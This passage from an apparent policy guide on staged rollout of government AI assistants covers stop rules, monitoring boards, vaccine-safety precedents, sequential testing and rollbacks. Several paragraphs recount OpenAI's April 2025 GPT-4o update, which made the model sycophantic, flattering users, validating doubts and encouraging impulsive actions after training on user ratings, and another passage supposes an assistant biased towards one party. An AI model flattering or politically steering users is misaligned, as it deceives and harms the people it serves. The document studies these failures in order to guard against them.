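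The evidence of benefit is weaker. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful, but only 45 people responded, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points even if they were typical. The pilots also had no comparison group of similar people using the ordinary website. GDS could have offered Chat to a randomly chosen half of the app's users for three months and counted how many people in each half phoned a call centre. This would have cost little extra and tested its claim that Chat saves people time.

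### Stage sizes for a country of 10 million adults

Suppose a ministry in a country of 10 million adults plans stages of 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 users. If a harmful event happens to each user with probability $p$ during a stage, the chance that it happens to none of $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If an event affects a fraction $p$ of users, a stage needs about $3/p$ users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. For an event that affects one user in 1,000, that means about 3,000 users.

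| How often the event happens | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 users | Among 30,000 | Among 300,000 | People affected if all 10 million use the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 users | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 10 |

The first stage is worthwhile because a fault that would hurt 10,000 people in a national launch hurts about three in the first stage, and the ministry will probably have the chance to see it. By the same rule, the 641 users of the GOV.UK app pilot could be expected to reveal only problems affecting at least about one user in 200, which is a good reason for the quiet release that followed.

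The figures in the table hold only if somebody notices each case. If only one victim in five complains, the first stage needs 15,000 users to give the same chance of hearing about a one-in-1,000 harm. Checking a random sample of conversations helps, but reviewers may not spot a wrong answer about an obscure benefit unless they know its rules well.

The table also applies to each group separately. If 2% of the first 3,000 users speak a minority language, that is only 60 people, and a fault that affects one in 20 speakers of that language could fail to appear among them. The ministry could instead invite 600 speakers, which would probably reveal any fault affecting at least one in 200.

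Seeing a case is much easier than showing that the assistant caused it. If the assistant tells someone to send her application to an office that closed years ago, one case is enough to prove the fault. An eviction or a suicide could have happened anyway. Suppose one person in 10,000 suffers some such event without the assistant, and the assistant doubles the risk. To detect this with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need

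$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0001+0.0002)}{(0.0001)^2}\approx 235{,}000$$

people in each of two groups, even with individual assignment. The third stage has 300,000 users, so it would be large enough only if the ministry followed a comparison group of similar size. With whole towns, it would need more.

Where the users live matters as much as how many there are. Three thousand users scattered across the country are 0.03% of adults, which is enough to find wrong answers but too few to affect any queue. For the second stage, the ministry could choose ten towns of 5,000 adults by lot and have ten similar towns wait as a comparison. If 60% of adults sign up, that gives 30,000 users, with enough in each town to show how the assistant affects the appeals office. With ten towns in each group, the comparison can reveal a huge delay but not a small one.

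The third stage could use a hundred such towns in each group. With a $\rho$ of 0.01, each group would provide at most as much information as 10,000 independent people. That is enough to detect a rise in serious mistakes from 1.0% to 1.5% if the ministry checks several hundred claims per town, but not a rise to 1.2%.

Any of the three stages could miss an event that affects one user in a million, and a short stage will miss slow effects however many people take part. If a disability claim takes 12 weeks to decide, a six-week stage will end before anyone knows whether the assistant's advice worked. The ministry should base each stage's length on the slowest outcome it wants to measure, and keep measuring after the national launch.

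### The cost of making people wait

If the assistant is good, a cautious rollout makes people wait longer for its help. Suppose that each year it would help one adult in 200 claim a $600 benefit that they would otherwise miss. In the same country of 10 million adults, that is 50,000 people and $30 million a year, or $2.5 million for each month of delay.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a fault that costs one user in 1,000 a one-off $3,000. A national launch would then cost 10,000 people a total of $30 million, so the expected loss is $6 million. A two-month first stage costs about $5 million in missed benefits and has a 95% chance of including at least one case, so it is just about worth it. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would cost only $3 million in total. On money alone, avoiding that loss couldn't justify another four months at $2.5 million each, even if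 the ministry were certain the fault existed.

This calculation leaves out a lot, most of which favours waiting. People who miss a benefit this year may be able to claim it next year, but they can't easily get back a home lost because of a wrong answer. The $30 million benefit is also a guess until a trial tests it. If the assistant leaves people worse off, waiting loses no benefit and prevents a lot of harm. But delay is worst for people who can't afford a commercial assistant or a lawyer, and they rarely have much say in the timetable.

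The ministry can reduce the harm of waiting without giving up the comparison. It could accept late claims from the waiting towns or backdate missed benefits to when the first towns started, which would remove much of the financial loss. It could also give the waiting towns extra counter staff, though the trial would then compare the assistant with a better-staffed office. That may be the more useful comparison, since the ministry could spend the same money on either.

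Everyone who waits should know when their turn is due and what could delay it. If an early result is overwhelmingly good, the ministry should bring the date forward, as long as it decided beforehand what would count as overwhelming. Otherwise it will be tempted to do so after the first encouraging month, when the slowest claims from the first towns are still undecided.

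## Writing the rules for stopping before launch

A ministry should write its stop rules before launch, when nobody knows which results they will have to explain. Once the trial is running, it will be as tempted to explain away bad results as to celebrate good ones too early. By the third week of a stage, the minister has given interviews and thousands of people rely on the assistant. If evictions rise, somebody will point out that rents went up too, and may well be right.

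### The parts of a stop rule

A stop rule needs a measure, a comparison, a threshold, someone to decide, a deadline and an action. The comparison is usually a background rate, which is how often an event happens among comparable people who don't use the assistant. The table shows a rule about wrong deadlines for benefits, first as a cautious ministry might write it and then in a form that people could apply.

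| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Serious errors | Wrong deadlines in a random sample of 2,000 of the assistant's answers each week |
| Comparison | Normal levels | Wrong deadlines in 2,000 answers from the ministry's phone line in the same week |
| Threshold | A significant increase | At least 20 more wrong answers than the phone line |
| Who decides | The programme team | An independent monitoring board |
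| Deadline | As soon as possible | Within 24 hours of the weekly count |
| Action | Review the programme | Switch off answers about deadlines and send those users to the phone line |

The programme team could hardly break the vague rule, because it could always call 30 extra errors insignificant and announce a review. The usable rule's limit of 20 might be too high, but people can argue about that before launch.

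The action in the usable rule is deliberately narrow, because a board that can only close the whole programme will hesitate to do so over one faulty feature.

The rule should also cover missing data. If the rollout continues when a weekly count doesn't arrive, a supplier can hide a bad week by sending the figures late. A sensible default is to admit no new users until the count arrives.

### Monitoring boards and early results in clinical trials

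Large medical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who look at the results while the trial is running and recommend that the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, continue, change or stop it. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for companies, recommends that members have no financial ties to the sponsor apart from their fee, and no strong views about the treatment. Members should agree a written charter, ideally before anyone joins the trial, that sets out when they meet, what data they see and what they may recommend.

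Usually only the committee and its statisticians see the results for each group. In the lecture slides *Data Monitoring Committees*, Fleming (2018) compares ten cancer trials that kept interim results confidential with ten that shared them more widely. Recruitment declined in five of the trials that shared results and in none of the confidential ones. Two of those five also stopped early when they shouldn't have. Two research groups ran these trials, so confidentiality may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ministry that published a weekly league table of towns would probably change how people used the assistant. It could instead publish full results after each stage and announce any safety problem immediately.

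Early results can also be badly misleading. Fleming describes a trial of two HIV drugs in which 39 patients on one drug had developed AIDS or died by August 1991, compared with 19 on the other. If the drugs were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time. A year later, the count was 130 on each drug.

Trials guard against this with stopping boundaries, which set how strong the evidence must be at each look. That strength is measured by a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no difference. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With four equally spaced looks and a total 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring one treatment better, it requires the following p-values.

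| Share of planned events so far | Largest p-value that allows stopping |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.0015 |
| 75% | 0.009 |
| 100% | 0.022 |

The gap of 39 to 19 came at about the first look, and its p-value was far above the boundary of 0.00001. The boundary still allows some early decisions. A colon cancer trial reported its results after 301 of a planned 500 deaths because the p-value for survival was 0.003, below the boundary of 0.005 at that point. Longer follow-up confirmed the benefit. After seven years, 56% of treated patients were alive, compared with 43% of the others.

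A ministry could use this boundary to decide whether good results justify giving the assistant to the waiting towns early. It's too strict for deciding whether to stop for harm, because people would keep getting hurt while the board waited for evidence at the one-in-100,000 level. The FDA also considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping. It wants committees to consider benefits when they judge harms, since a treatment with side effects can still be worth having.

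The main weakness of these committees is that they only advise, and the sponsor makes the final decision. FDA rules require a committee only for emergency research conducted without consent. In a national programme the sponsor is the ministry, so the committee should report directly to the regulator, which can order a pause. It also has to review the data much more often than the malaria pilot's did, because a supplier may replace the model several times in six months.

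### The RotaShield vaccine

RotaShield was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In trials before its approval in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. That difference could easily have been due to chance. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials watched for it after approval.

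By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares this with the background rate. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants normally have the condition each year. In the week after each dose, chance alone should therefore have produced about

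$$1{,}500{,}000\times\frac{1}{52}\times\frac{51}{100{,}000}\approx 15$$

cases. So the raw count looked perfectly normal.

CDC was still worried. Doctors and parents do not report every case, so the true number was probably higher. Twelve of the 15 infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, although doctors may be more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination. Two small studies, in California and Minnesota, found rates of around 300 per 100,000 infants a year in the week after vaccination. Neither was large enough to settle the question, and the Californian figure was based on a single case.

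CDC nevertheless recommended postponing vaccination until November. Waiting would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and better data would arrive before then. The manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine.

The better data confirmed the suspicion. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk of intussusception rose 20 to 30 times in the two weeks after the first dose, or one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. An advisory committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October 1999, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market that month. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by then, so the vaccine had probably caused at least 50 to 100 cases.

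CDC's temporary pause is a good model for a stop rule because CDC required much less evidence for it than the committee later had for withdrawal. If the rule had allowed a pause only after proof, doctors would have kept vaccinating infants through the summer.

The right decision also depended on the country. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year but an estimated 600,000 worldwide. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* points out that the balance of risks and benefits could differ where the disease does more damage. Similarly, pausing a benefits assistant does little harm if people can use a good phone line instead, but much more if their only alternative is a three-month queue.

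### Checking every week

Two scares, over RotaShield and the painkiller Vioxx, persuaded American officials to look for harm sooner. Vioxx left the market in 2004, and some critics think its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier. Researchers have therefore checked new vaccines every week since 2005, using the health records of about nine million people, as Davis (2013) describes in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. When they first tried the method on old data, it easily found the RotaShield problem.

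Weekly checks create a statistical difficulty. Suppose 300,000 people use a national assistant, and one person in 10,000 normally goes to hospital each week because of poisoning, including overdoses. The ministry should expect 30 admissions a week among users even if the assistant is harmless, and the number will vary by chance. If the board tests each week's count at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent weeks is

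$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%.$$

To keep the total near 5%, the board has to raise the weekly threshold to 46 admissions. This makes real harm harder to detect, as the table shows.

| Weekly threshold | Chance of a false alarm in 12 weeks | Chance of an alarm in any one week if admissions rise by half | If admissions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 admissions | 43% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 46 admissions | 5% | 46% | 97% |
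| 50 admissions | 0.6% | 25% | 92% |

If the assistant actually raised admissions by 50%, a threshold of 46 would trigger the rule in a little under half of weeks. The board would notice after about two weeks on average, by which time the assistant would have caused about 30 extra admissions.

#### Using the running total

A weekly threshold also wastes information, because the board judges each week's count without considering earlier weeks. If admissions rose by a fifth, to 36 a week, they would reach the threshold of 46 in only about 6% of weeks, even though the running total would provide stronger and stronger evidence of a rise. Continuous sequential testing solves this by testing the running total each time new data arrive, with a threshold that accounts for the repeated tests.

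The usual version for vaccines is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If $c$ is the number of events so far and $\mu$ is the number expected, then whenever $c$ is above $\mu$ the researchers calculate

$$(\mu-c)+c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}.$$

A signal occurs when the result reaches a critical value, which is 4.188 for monitoring that ends after 400 expected events, about 13 weeks in this example. The board would act if total admissions reached 48 after one week, 154 after four weeks or 417 after 12 weeks. If admissions rose by a fifth, the total would be about 432 by week 12, enough to trigger the rule.

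The method is also fast. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that, when monitoring can run to 200 expected events, it detects a 50% increase in the event rate after an average of 33 expected events. Here, that would take just over a week if data arrive continuously. The test can signal after only one or two events, so they suggest requiring at least three to six first. This allows a slightly lower critical value, which can make the test more sensitive and faster. In a separate comparison, Silva and Kulldorff advise testing as soon as any new data arrive.

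An older version of the test required researchers to choose in advance how large a risk to look for. Davis recalls that the test gave opposite results for a new childhood vaccine depending on whether the team looked for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. The newer test estimates the size of the risk from the data instead.

#### Getting the comparison right

This arithmetic doesn't help if the expected number is wrong. In Davis's early trials of the system, a new whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the less safe one it replaced, until the researchers corrected for the health plans having become better at recording seizures. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of American children, treats comparison with past rates only as a rapid screen, because such comparisons can't rule out many other explanations.

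Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a simple check for this problem in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. They went back through the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people as if they had been testing them every month, and included colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that nobody thinks the vaccines cause. A signal for it would have suggested a fault in the comparison, but they found no such signal. They did find signals for heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions, at points before the authorities had acted on either. This is encouraging, although the researchers chose these conditions after the vaccines' side effects were known.

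A ministry could include appendicitis in its monitoring. If admissions for appendicitis also rise among users, those users probably differ from the comparison population in some way unrelated to the assistant.

It is usually best to compare admissions with those in towns still waiting for the assistant, over the same weeks. Admissions in those towns also vary by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. With equal numbers of people in both groups, the weekly rule would need a gap of roughly 20 admissions instead of 16, and a larger one if towns differ much from each other.

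### What OpenAI's mental health estimates leave open

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

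At the same rates, a national assistant with 300,000 weekly users would have 450 users with signs of suicidal planning and 210 with signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from these counts what the assistant caused, though a minister who saw them might want to shut it down immediately. Someone who is already suicidal may talk to a chatbot because it's three in the morning and nobody else is awake. She would be counted whether the conversation helped her, harmed her or made no difference.

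The count also depends on the detection software. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose 300 of the 300,000 users are in crisis, and the software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 570 people, 270 correctly and 300 wrongly. If an update made it wrongly flag one in 500, the total would rise to about 870, even though no more users were in crisis.

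OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and methods, so later figures may not be comparable with these. That is sensible for research but causes a problem for a stop rule, because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes, most sequential tests assume that data from earlier looks will not change. The supplier should therefore keep one version of the software for the whole stage or run each new version over the old conversations too.

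Two other measures would be more useful. The board could count bad replies to people in crisis, since the model certainly wrote them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This measure is still imprecise, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A stop rule should therefore use several raters and ignore small changes.

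The board could also compare hospital admissions for self-harm in towns with and without the assistant. This comes closer to what the public wants to know, but it needs many towns, and the data may arrive weeks late.

### False alarms or missed harm

The choice between 40 and 46 depends on what happens when the count reaches the threshold. In the earlier example of a country with 10 million adults, each month without the assistant cost $2.5 million in unclaimed benefits. At that rate, a week's pause for 300,000 users would cost about $17,000. Preventing even a few poisonings would be worth more than that, so a 43% chance of one unnecessary pause in three months seems acceptable.

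The ministry could use two thresholds, as the American authorities in effect did with RotaShield. At 40 admissions, it would stop accepting new users, and doctors would examine the cases within two days. At 46, it would also pause health answers for existing users. Shutting the programme down for good, however, would require a proper study.

A false alarm may also cut people off from the assistant halfway through a benefit claim, and a board that has raised three false alarms will find it harder to get attention for a real one. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of measures. If the board tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in the first week. Davis's team asked each health plan for only five to ten simple variables a week, partly because researchers always want more and the extra work can overwhelm the monitoring. A ministry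 should write formal stopping rules for a handful of harms and review the rest less formally.

Software can make some of these decisions. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide to the company's online tests, recommends automatic shutdown when a test does obvious damage. This happened when a bug in a test on the Bing search engine sent users to an error page. Automatic shutdown works best when the fault is obvious and a mistaken shutdown would do little harm. People should decide whether to stop a trial when hospital admissions rise, because software can't tell whether a local factory fire caused the increase.

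#### When one event is enough

Some events justify action without statistics. The FDA gives the example of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, where a single case can be enough to judge whether a drug was the cause. A heart attack in an older patient is just as serious but is much weaker evidence, since it could easily have happened without the drug.

Conversation logs often provide the evidence that an assistant has a dangerous fault. If a log shows the assistant explaining a suicide method to a distressed user, the fault is dangerous even if she is unharmed. The ministry's list of such events might also include the assistant showing one resident another's file or submitting a benefit claim without permission. In each case, staff should switch off the feature within hours and look for other people affected.

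The list has to be short, because even a one-in-10-million failure would occur every two days in the earlier example of a country with five million users. If every such failure stopped the whole programme, it would hardly ever run. This favours narrow actions and quick repairs, but some people will reasonably conclude that an assistant that fails lethally so often shouldn't be in national use at all.

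### Harms that are hard to count

Dependence has no obvious event to count. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but that figure includes only people whose messages reveal it. It would not include someone who has forgotten how to fill in a form because they rely on the assistant to do it.

The ministry can still test for some kinds of dependence. Every three months it could ask 500 users and 500 people in waiting towns to find a benefit deadline without an assistant. If users become clearly worse at this than the comparison group, the ministry could change the assistant to teach people where to look. Lack of practice alone seems a poor reason to withdraw the assistant, just as weaker mental arithmetic is a poor reason to ban calculators. Losing the ability to notice a wrong answer is more worrying, so the test should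 also include wrong answers for people to spot.

A stop rule for political influence is even harder to write. If an assistant shifted the votes of 1% of its five million users, that would be 50,000 votes, but nobody could identify them afterwards, and every answer might look defensible. The rule should therefore be based on the assistant's answers. Testers could ask it the same questions about parties and policies every week from different accounts, and reviewers from across the political spectrum could judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If most reviewers on both sides agree that the answers favour one party, the assistant should stop answering such questions until the supplier fixes the bias. The ministry could also refuse all model updates in the two months before an election, except for urgent safety repairs.

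For harms that can't be counted even this way, the rule can require regular reviews instead of setting a numerical threshold. The board would have to decide every six months whether the evidence justifies continuing, and publish its reasons. If it fails to reach a decision, the programme cannot take on new users. This is weaker than a numerical threshold, since a board that favours the programme can always find reasons to continue. But a ministry that writes rules only for harms it can count may end up calling the assistant safe without having checked for the others.

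### Incident reporting

A board can act only on events it hears about. The American vaccine system depended on voluntary reports from doctors and families, but manufacturers had to pass on every report they received. Two American states now require something similar of large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

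The length of the wait matters when harm is continuing. In the poisoning example, a 50% rise means 15 extra admissions a week, so about 32 more people would go to hospital during a 15-day wait, compared with six or seven during a 72-hour wait. An incident may also have gone on for weeks before anyone at the company noticed it.

These laws mainly cover the most serious failures of the most powerful models. An assistant giving out a thousand wrong benefit deadlines would probably not count as a critical safety incident, and a small supplier may not be covered. The ministry should therefore put its own reporting deadlines in the contract. It could require the supplier to report any event on the short list within 24 hours and to send the ordinary counts automatically every week. The initial report should require only a few facts, because a supplier that must explain the cause first has an excuse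 to wait.

Caseworkers, doctors and people who don't use the assistant should be able to report problems directly to the board, because they may see effects that don't appear in the conversations the supplier sees. A hospital may treat a patient who followed the assistant's advice, and a landlord may be the first to learn that someone missed a rent payment.

### How stop rules fail

The most common weakness is probably that the people who run the programme also judge it. Letting a separate board decide when to stop helps only if the board is competent, and Fleming reports that just 8% of members of medical monitoring committees had any training for the role. A new board for AI assistants would have even less experience. Before launch, its members could practise on invented datasets, some containing a real but hidden harm and others only chance variation.

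If a pause recommended by the board takes effect only when the minister agrees, the minister can delay it by taking a long time to respond. It would be better for the pause to start automatically. The regulator could then lift the pause if it published its reasons.

Other rules fail because they use a measure that improves when the service gets worse. When Microsoft News replaced a button for Outlook, its email service, with one for the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%. Microsoft found that confused users were clicking repeatedly, and the increase shrank rapidly day by day. Longer conversations with a benefits assistant may also mean that people can't get an answer. User ratings are not much more reliable, since people may enjoy flattery, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The ministry should count correctly completed claims and treat more time spent in the app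 as a worse result.

A comparison can also hide a fault that both groups share. Elsewhere in the guide, Microsoft describes a test on its news page in which a configuration error removed the search box for both groups. Comparing the two groups showed nothing wrong, and the company found the damage only by comparing them with users outside the test. If a ministry compares two versions of its assistant, both may use the same outdated list of benefit offices, so it also needs to compare them with a group of people who use the counter instead.

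Organisers might change a threshold as the count approaches it. They can have a good reason, such as a mistake in the background rate. But if they set the expected number of admissions at 30 before launch and raise it to 38 in the week that actual admissions reach 45, the public has good reason to be suspicious. The ministry should publish the rules before each stage. Only the board should be able to correct them, and it should show the results under the old and new rules side by side.

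The regulator should also rehearse a shutoff. A few weeks before launch, it could add 50 fictitious admissions to a test system's weekly data and time how long someone takes to switch off the right feature. It may find that the only engineer with the password is on holiday, or that the contract requires the supplier's consent first.

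## Switching an assistant off or back to an earlier version

Going back to an earlier model does not correct the mistakes an assistant has already made. Even if an engineer can switch off a faulty feature within ten minutes in a rehearsal, a real assistant may have spent four days telling people the wrong deadline for housing support before anyone finds the fault. Some people will have acted on it. The assistant may also have saved the wrong date in its notes about them, or sent off forms that nobody has checked.

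Switching an assistant off can also cause harm, especially if people have come to rely on it. The ministry therefore has to plan repairs and a replacement service before they are needed.

### What a rollback has to reverse

An assistant includes a model and system instructions, which tell the model how to behave and which it receives before every conversation. It may also have tools for booking appointments, a memory of earlier conversations, and permission to use other computer systems. A bad update can affect all of these.

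| Layer | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Send conversations to the previous model | Answers that people have already read |
| System instructions | Restore the previous text | Faults in the model itself |
| Features | Switch off the faulty tool | Half-finished tasks |
| Stored memories | Delete or correct what the faulty version wrote | Errors that nobody can trace to that version |
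| Agents' permissions | Cancel the keys that let the agent into other systems | Requests that those systems have already accepted |
| Data already collected | Delete it and tell partners to delete their copies | Models already trained on it |
| Actions already taken | Withdraw or correct each one | Missed deadlines, letters already sent and money already spent |

The first three are fairly easy because the supplier controls them centrally. Memories are harder. Suppose a faulty version misreads Marek's pension letter and records his monthly pension as €1,900 instead of €1,400. The ministry restores the old model, which reads the note and puts the same wrong figure on his next heating form. Each note should therefore include its date and the version that wrote it. Staff can then find the suspect notes and ask Marek to confirm them. Deleting everything from that week would be quicker, but might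 also delete his new address.

An agent keeps its permissions when the model changes, and tasks already in a queue may still run. It's usually best to revoke the agent's access keys first, then change the model, then start repairs. But this can interrupt a task partway through, for example after the agent has cancelled a patient's old clinic appointment and before it has booked the new one. Before launch, the ministry should make sure the system can list all unfinished tasks so that a person can complete them.

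Correcting what a faulty version has already done takes the most work. If it submitted 12,000 forms and a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each one, the checks take 2,000 hours. If nobody recorded which version submitted each form, staff might have to check all 60,000 forms from that period, which would take 10,000 hours.

The conversations from the faulty days are evidence of who received bad advice, so the ministry should keep them until the repairs are finished and then delete them. To protect privacy, only the repair team should have access to them in the meantime.

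### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is probably the best-documented rollback of an AI assistant. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because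 users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its checks before release did not include a test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

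OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

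OpenAI responded quickly, which shows why an operator should be able to change the instructions and the model separately. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update reached all of them within two days. If OpenAI had given it to 1% of users over that weekend, about 5 million people would have had it. But a slower release might not have revealed the fault. The A/B test was already a small release and its results were encouraging, so OpenAI needed a way to measure sycophancy at least as much as it needed more time.

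OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier account, OpenAI also said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

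These changes are sensible, but they are promises by the same company that decides whether to launch. A ministry could put them in its contract. For example, if two experienced testers object to an update, the contract could require the supplier to hold it back until a named official has answered them in writing.

The rollback also changed only later answers, so someone who resigned on Saturday because the chatbot encouraged it would still have been without a job on Tuesday. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting individual users who might have acted on bad advice.

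### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version, users lost a version they had used for only a few days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and most users lost access to it without a transition period.

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and soon brought the model back as an option for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

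*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of complaints about OpenAI's change of model in ChatGPT. About 13% described practical dependence, such as having built work around the old model's habits. About 27% described a personal attachment, and some of their writers sounded as if a friend had died. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% against 15%). Only 381 accounts wrote all these posts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users. But they suggest that people were angry about how OpenAI made the change as well as about the new model.

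GPT-4o's return didn't fully restore the old service. From September, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The safety argument for this was good, since some models handle a crisis better than others. But a user could see GPT-4o's name on the screen while a different model answered her.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The share was also bound to be low once only paying customers could choose the model.

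Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted continued access, and 12% wanted a fairer transition. Only 1% asked for compensation or another remedy for their losses. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has checked only part of its work so far, so the shares may change. People who have lost a benefit payment would surely ask for compensation more often than people who have lost a favourite chatbot.

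#### Evidence of distress

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the harm. It lists 30 occasions on which a company changed or removed an AI that people used for companionship, including both GPT-4o episodes. The researchers had enough data to study 19 of them, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify the posts by signs of distress, and used three unrelated forums to allow for other events.

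After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it showed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 12%, though the plausible range is from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. These are small changes. If one post in 100 showed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, about 1.1 in 100 would afterwards.

The odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% when a change removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship. Loneliness rose by a further 49% when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Several of these effects faded over the following days.

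This evidence is limited because the researchers measured what people wrote in public and have no clinical data. They included most of the changes partly because users had complained. With only 19 events, they also can't easily separate the effect of practical help from other differences between companies. Still, the results agree with research on Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play in 2023. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that negative posts stayed more common for close to a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which that change caused a stronger sense of loss than the switch to GPT-5.

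None of this justifies keeping a dangerous version running. A model that flatters people in distress may harm the same users who would grieve most if it disappeared. But a rollback does hurt some users, and the harm probably grows the longer they have used the version. This is a reason to catch faults early, and to treat an urgent safety fault differently from a routine retirement, which can usually wait a few months.

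### Italy's order on ChatGPT

A government can also switch off an assistant for a whole country. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this at the start of April 2023 by stopping OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

#### What happened to programmers

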